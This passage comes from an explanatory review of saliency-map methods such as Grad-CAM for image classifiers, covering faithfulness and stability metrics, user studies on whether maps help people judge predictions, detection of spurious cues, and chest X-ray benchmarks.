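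*On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023) confirms a persistent bias of this kind towards blurry maps. The random-removal result suggests that the bias arises because neighbouring pixels are similar. A network can learn to fill in thousands of scattered gaps, but it can't recover a dog's head from the pixels around a solid hole. A precise map of scattered pixels can score worse than a blurry one for this reason alone.

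Another problem with retraining is that it tests a new network, which may use evidence that the original ignored. If the original recognises dogs by their heads, a correct map marks the heads. But when these are removed, the new network can learn to recognise dogs by their paws, so accuracy barely falls and the map looks wrong. Hooker and colleagues acknowledge that redundant information can make a good map look bad, and they remove pixels in several stages to find the point where the last of that information is gone. The shape of the removed area can also reveal the class, since a dog-shaped patch of grey is still recognisable as a dog.

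### Ninety states of three networks

Most of these tests used finished networks. In *How a Model's Architecture and Performance Influences Explainability*, Göller, Amjad and colleagues (2026) examined how the scores change during training. They trained VGG-16, ResNet-50 and ConvNeXt-Tiny, a more recent convolutional design, on ten subsets of ImageNet with 80 classes each, then chose three of the subsets for the evaluation. For each design and chosen subset, they kept ten training checkpoints with accuracies between about 10% and 80%, for a total of 90 networks. They applied Grad-CAM and CRAFT to each network. CRAFT divides a layer's activations into recurring visual concepts and estimates how much each concept matters.

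For Grad-CAM, faithfulness was measured as the correlation between a region's value in the map and the change in the prediction when that region is removed. This correlation showed no consistent trend with the classifier's accuracy in any of the three designs.

The abstract nevertheless reports that faithfulness improved with training for ResNet-50 and ConvNeXt-Tiny. That finding comes from only two of CRAFT's three measures, one based on removing concepts and the other on retraining without them. Faithfulness did not improve for VGG-16.

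Grad-CAM's similarity scores on the randomisation tests were all zero or close to it. Göller and colleagues attribute these scores, which would otherwise count as a perfect pass, to a known problem with noise in gradient-based methods, and conclude that the measures do not suit Grad-CAM. In the 2018 experiments, by contrast, Grad-CAM's maps were among those that changed least when measured by SSIM. The results seem to depend at least as much on the similarity measure as on the method being tested.

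The researchers also added slight noise to the photographs and measured how much the maps changed. According to the abstract, the maps of ResNet-50 and ConvNeXt-Tiny became less sensitive to noise as training progressed. But according to the detailed results, Grad-CAM's sensitivity rose strongly with accuracy for VGG-16 and ResNet-50, and slightly for ConvNeXt-Tiny late in training. The results are more reliable because they describe the measurements for each network. Of the three networks, ConvNeXt-Tiny had the most stable Grad-CAM maps and VGG-16 had the least stable.

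### Reliability under small changes

Sengupta, Maharjan and colleagues (2026), in *Reliable Explanations or Random Noise?*, treat stability as a property of its own. They argue that an explanation should hardly change in four situations: when the input contains a little noise, when two inputs carry the same information, when an update leaves the model's behaviour nearly the same, and when the data shift slightly. For each one they apply many small changes, compute the average distance $\Delta$ between the original explanation and the new ones, and convert it to an index:

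$$\text{ERI} = \frac{1}{1+\Delta}$$

An average distance of 0.25 gives an index of 0.8, and an explanation that never changes has an index of 1. The tests covered brain recordings, movement data, electricity demand and the small photographs of CIFAR-10. Sengupta and colleagues found widespread instability in popular methods, including integrated gradients and SHAP, which is based on Shapley values.

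This kind of instability is a practical problem. If a hospital updates its classifier and the diagnoses stay the same but the maps change, a doctor can't tell whether the network now uses different evidence. It might, since two networks can reach the same answers in different ways, and in that case a faithful map should change.

A high index does not mean that a map is correct either. A method that marked the centre of every photograph would score a perfect 1, and guided backpropagation would have an advantage whenever an update changed only the upper layers, because it is insensitive to them. Sengupta and colleagues therefore present the index as a complement to tests of faithfulness. The index also depends on the scale of the maps. Doubling all values in the example doubles the distance to 0.5 and lowers the index from 0.8 to 0.67, so methods need a common scale before they can be compared.

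## What people learn from the maps

A map can reflect a network correctly and still mislead the person who reads it. Selvaraju and colleagues therefore tested their maps on online workers when they introduced Grad-CAM, with encouraging results. Larger controlled studies from 2021 onwards used harder tasks and found smaller benefits.

### Naming the class in a picture

For their first test, Selvaraju and colleagues chose Pascal VOC photographs that contained objects of exactly two classes. They made a picture for one class at a time with guided backpropagation, with the deconvnet, and with each of these multiplied by Grad-CAM. They then asked 43 workers which of the two objects the picture showed. The workers answered correctly in 44.44% of cases with guided backpropagation, 53.33% with the deconvnet and 61.23% with Guided Grad-CAM. (One version of the paper also gives 61.23% for the deconvnet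 multiplied by Grad-CAM, yet ranks Guided Grad-CAM first.)

As Selvaraju and colleagues explain in a workshop paper, the workers chose between the two classes in the photograph, so guessing would give 50%. The 44.44% for guided backpropagation most likely means that the workers couldn't tell the classes apart, since the method gives almost the same picture for both. The test used 90 combinations of photograph and class with nine ratings each, or 810 answers per method. Nine people who see the same picture tend to make the same mistake, so these answers shouldn't be treated as independent. If they were independent, 44.44% would be about three standard errors below 50%, and the pictures would have to be pushing people towards the wrong object. On the cautious assumption that the nine people always agreed, there would be only 90 independent results, which would put 44.44% about one standard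 error below 50% and 61.23% about two above.

This test measures whether a picture identifies a class, not whether it explains the network's score. If someone cut out the object by hand, without running a network, workers would name it nearly every time. Selvaraju and colleagues also tested only the versions with fine detail, not the plain Grad-CAM heatmap.

### Choosing the better network

The second test compared VGG-16 with AlexNet, which is less accurate on Pascal VOC (a mean average precision of 69.20%, against 79.09% for VGG-16). Selvaraju and colleagues used only photographs that both networks had classified correctly. They showed 54 workers one map from each network and asked which network seemed more reliable, on a scale from −2 to 2, where positive scores favoured VGG-16. The average score was 1.00 with guided backpropagation and 1.27 with Guided Grad-CAM.

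The workers therefore preferred the better network even though the two had given identical answers. But most of this effect appeared without Grad-CAM, which added only 0.27. The workers may also have been judging how clean the pictures were. VGG-16 has smaller filters than AlexNet, which helps make its guided pictures cleaner. Testing a pair in which the less accurate network produced the cleaner pictures would show whether the workers were responding to accuracy or cleanness.

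Selvaraju and colleagues describe the aim as appropriate trust, which includes distrusting a network when it is wrong. Every prediction in this test was right, so the test did not measure whether the maps help people distrust wrong predictions.

### Doctors and nurses

The best-known case of a map exposing a fault comes from the same paper. Selvaraju and colleagues trained a VGG-16 to distinguish doctors from nurses, using the top 250 results for each word from an image search engine. The model did well on other images from the search engine but reached only 82% accuracy on a test set balanced by sex.

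Grad-CAM maps for a network trained to distinguish doctors from nurses highlighted faces and hairstyles. The network mislabelled several female doctors as nurses and male nurses as doctors. The researchers then checked the image search results used for training and found that 78% of the doctors were men and 93% of the nurses were women. They added male nurses and female doctors to the training images, kept the number per class the same, and retrained the network. Its accuracy rose to 90%, and in the published examples its maps now highlighted white coats, stethoscopes and short sleeves.

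Sorting the errors by sex would have revealed the same pattern without the maps, and more directly, because a map that highlights a face doesn't show which property of the face matters. It could be age, glasses or a surgical mask. Counting the men and women in the training images would have revealed the cause. The improvement from 82% to 90% came from the new images, and anyone who had done the count could have made the same change.

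The maps also show only part of what the first network relied on. A classifier that used only sex would correctly label 78% of the doctors and 93% of the nurses in the search results, or 85.5% overall, but only 50% of a balanced test set. The first network correctly labeled 82% of that set, so it must also have used a good deal of other evidence.

By repeatedly marking faces, the maps did suggest sex as a possible cause of the errors, an idea someone must have before sorting the errors by sex. Selvaraju and colleagues fairly call the experiment a proof of concept. It shows that a map can lead someone to the right question, but not how often people who don't already know the answer would ask it.

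### Convincing maps for wrong answers

Selvaraju and colleagues also examined photographs that VGG-16 had misclassified, including one of a volcano that it had labelled "sandbar". They concluded that seemingly unreasonable predictions have reasonable explanations. Such explanations help a researcher who already knows that the answer is wrong, but they can mislead a user who doesn't into trusting it.

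Kim, Meister and colleagues (2021), in *HIVE*, measured that danger. They recruited 50 online workers for each of 19 studies, covering Grad-CAM and three other methods. In one task, a worker saw a photograph with the map for the network's prediction and judged whether the prediction was correct. In another, the worker saw maps for four classes and had to pick the correct class, and then the class that the network had predicted. Kim and colleagues hid the names of the classes so that workers had to rely on the maps. The results for Grad-CAM were:

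| | Birds, network right | Birds, network wrong | ImageNet, network right | ImageNet, network wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judged the prediction correct | 72.4% | 67.2% | 70.8% | 55.2% |
| Picked the correct class out of four | 71.2% | 26.4% | 51.2% | 30.0% |
| Picked the network's class out of four | 69.2% | 53.6% | 48.0% | 35.6% |

With the bird photographs, workers believed 67.2% of the wrong predictions, only slightly less than the percentage of right ones they believed. If half of the predictions had been wrong, workers would have judged 52.6% of all predictions correctly, little better than chance.

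Kim and colleagues attribute this to confirmation bias. However, they had no comparison group without maps, because people who saw neither maps nor class names would have had nothing to judge by. The study therefore can't show that the maps caused the belief. People may instead assume that a computer is usually right.

In the more informative four-class task, the maps gave workers some idea of what the network had chosen but not of whether it was right. When the network misidentified a bird, workers identified its answer in 53.6% of cases, about twice the rate of guessing, but they identified the correct species in only 26.4%, no better than guessing.

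The workers still valued explanations. They said they would switch to a network without them only if it were more accurate, by an average of 6.2 points for low-risk uses, such as identifying birds, and 10.9 points for high-risk ones, such as driving. These averages cover all four methods. People may therefore give up accuracy for maps that don't help them catch errors.

*On the Interpretability of Part-Prototype Based Classifiers* (2023) criticises HIVE for asking people to rate vague qualities on fine scales, which gives unreliable answers. That objection mainly concerns methods that explain an image by comparing it with pieces of training images. It applies less to the four-class task, where each answer is either right or wrong.

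### Accepting or rejecting a label

In practice, users see the predicted class and can draw on their own knowledge of the world. *The effectiveness of feature attribution methods* (Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen, 2021) tested this situation with 320 lay users. Each user saw a photograph with ResNet-34's label and confidence, and decided whether the label was correct. One group saw nothing else. Other groups also saw a Grad-CAM map, an Extremal Perturbation map, the three most similar training photographs of the predicted class, or a map from a program that marks the most prominent object without using the classifier.

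| Shown besides label and confidence | ImageNet | Dog breeds |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 72.44% | 61.71% |
| Grad-CAM | 72.58% | 60.56% |
| Extremal Perturbation | 73.85% | 56.67% |
| Most prominent object | 72.06% | 61.67% |
| Three similar training photographs | 76.08% | 57.20% |

On this measure Grad-CAM made practically no difference, but the researchers had deliberately filled the test with difficult cases. A third of the photographs were ordinary ones that the network got wrong, and another third contained invisible alterations that caused an error. Answering "no" every time would have scored about 67%, more than any group achieved on dogs.

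Nguyen and colleagues also estimated accuracy for unaltered photographs in their natural proportions. On ImageNet, a simple rule that accepted labels above a fixed confidence was right 80.79% of the time. People who saw only the label and the confidence reached 84.79%, and those given heatmaps reached up to 88.77%. This is the clearest benefit in any of the studies. However, the map of the most prominent object also beat the confidence score alone. That map contains no information about the classifier, so part of the gain must come from directing people's eyes to the object rather than from explaining the network.

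With dog breeds the benefit disappeared. The simple rule was right 81.14% of the time, compared with 76.45% for people with confidence scores or heatmaps. Nguyen and colleagues suggest that most people can check a label such as "teapot" but can't tell similar breeds apart. Photographs of the predicted breed supply the knowledge they lack, which a heatmap marking a dog's body doesn't, and people who had the photographs were right 82.88% of the time.

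Machine learning researchers also did better with similar photographs than with Grad-CAM maps. Five who knew Grad-CAM well judged 68.00% of labels correctly with its maps, while six who had similar photographs judged 76.67% correctly. With eleven participants, the difference is only suggestive.

Neither team found that better localisation made a map more useful. In Nguyen and colleagues' study, the correlation between users' accuracy and each of three localisation scores was at most 0.22, and Kim and colleagues found no meaningful relationship either. One of their Grad-CAM studies cost $70 to run, so expense is a poor reason to test maps only against hand-drawn boxes.

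### Cues that nobody suspects

The doctor and nurse case raised the hope that maps would expose shortcuts nobody had thought of. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) tested this in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* by building shortcuts into networks. One network estimated age groups from hand X-rays, and every training image in the pre-puberty group contained a hospital tag. Other networks learned to rely on a striped pattern or a blurred background.

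To confirm that a network relied on the cue, they added it to images that the network had assigned to other classes and counted how many the network reclassified into the cue's class. They called a network spurious if it reclassified more than 85% of the images, and normal if it reclassified fewer than 10%. They then compared maps from both kinds of network using the similarity measure SSIM.

On tagged hand X-rays, the spurious network's gradient maps had a similarity of 0.65 to an ideal map that marked only the tag. The normal network's maps scored 0.56, even though that network did not use the tag. Someone who saw a bright tag in the map could easily conclude that a sound network relied on it. Guided backpropagation scored highest for both networks, at 0.81 and 0.61, probably because it copies any sharp detail in the image. With the blurred background, the similarity for the spurious network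 fell to 0.21 for the gradient and 0.13 for guided backpropagation.

A cue can also have no location in the image. Adebayo and colleagues mention a network for detecting hip fractures that turned out to rely on the type of scanner. A scanner can affect the whole image, so a map may have no particular region to mark.

They also asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a model, whether they would recommend a dog-breed classifier for use, on a scale from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). Only some participants knew that the classifier might rely on a spurious cue. The table gives the median ratings. TCAV measures how much a class depends on a concept the user names, such as "striped".

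| Explanation | Normal, not warned | Normal, warned | Spurious, not warned | Spurious, warned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| SmoothGrad | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Most influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Only participants who had both a warning and TCAV rejected the spurious classifier. SmoothGrad lowered its median rating from 4 to 3, so the maps seem to have raised some doubt, but a 3 is neutral. The medians are also crude, since participants with a warning and no explanation rated the spurious classifier higher than the normal one, which makes sense only as noise. The study did not test Grad-CAM, whose coarse maps might do better with a large cue or worse with a small tag.

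*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) argues that some explanations may be effective for unknown cues after all, and proposes a score for comparing them. Such a score can show that explanations of sound and faulty networks differ, but a person who has only the faulty network still has to notice that something is wrong without a sound one to compare it with.

### Chest X-rays

Radiologists' outlines of disease on X-rays are a demanding standard for localisation. *Benchmarking saliency methods for chest X-ray interpretation* (Saporta, Gui and colleagues, 2021) compared seven methods with such outlines for ten kinds of finding. Two radiologists drew the reference outlines, and a separate group drew a second set to show how closely experts agree.

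Grad-CAM generally did best of the seven methods, but its overlap with the reference was still about a quarter lower on average than that of the second group of radiologists, and its brightest point fell inside the outline 29.4% less often. The gap was largest for lung lesions, where the overlap was 76.2% lower. Grad-CAM did worst on small findings and complex shapes, as one would expect from its coarse grid. Its overlap was higher than the radiologists' for consolidation and atelectasis, two findings that are often diffuse.

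Good classification did not guarantee good localisation. The networks recognised support devices, such as tubes and pacemakers, almost perfectly, with an AUROC of 0.969 (0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect). Yet Grad-CAM's brightest point was on the device in only 35.7% of cases. Saporta and colleagues note that either the map or the network could be responsible. The maps were better when the network was more confident, so doctors have most reason to doubt them in uncertain cases, where help would be most welcome.

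*Comparing radiologists' gaze and saliency maps generated by interpretability methods* (2021) used eye movements as the standard instead of outlines. On one measure, Grad-CAM matched a radiologist's gaze almost as well as another radiologist's gaze did, but on others it did much worse. The match was best when all abnormalities were given equal weight, including absent ones. Radiologists have to look for every possible disease, so where they look is poor evidence of what a network used for a particular diagnosis.

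Researchers can also be misled by how a map looks. *Saliency-driven explainable deep learning in medical imaging* used a test that restores parts of a chest X-ray and tracks the prediction. Grad-CAM scored 0.594 on it, while a random mask scored 0.683. The paper advises caution with the test, partly because Grad-CAM's maps had looked more focused and explainable. A random mask beating most methods is a good reason to doubt the test, but the maps' appearance is not, because the test is meant to check that impression.

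None of these comparisons measures whether a map improves a diagnosis. *Attention-based Saliency Maps Improve Interpretability of Pneumothorax Classification* (2023) describes a more direct test. Three radiologists looked for collapsed lungs in 160 X-rays, first with only the network's prediction and then with a map as well. Ten of the maps were random, which can show whether a reader finds even a random map helpful. Three readers and ten random maps are too few for firm conclusions about clinical use, but larger trials could follow the same plan.

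### When a map is worth consulting

The ImageNet users who benefited could recognise the objects themselves, so the map only had to show them where to look. In the doctor and nurse case, the researchers could interpret a highlighted face because they knew the stereotype. A map seems to help when the evidence is visible, confined to one place, and familiar to the person looking.

Even then, the choice of image and class matters. Adebayo and colleagues advise anyone who suspects that a classifier relies on a visible cue to pick images that contain it and compute the map for the class associated with the cue. For the hospital tag, that means computing the map for the "pre-puberty" score on a tagged X-ray.

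A map can mark the tag even when the network doesn't depend on it, so the next step is to paste the tag onto X-rays of adults and count how many the network then classifies as "pre-puberty".
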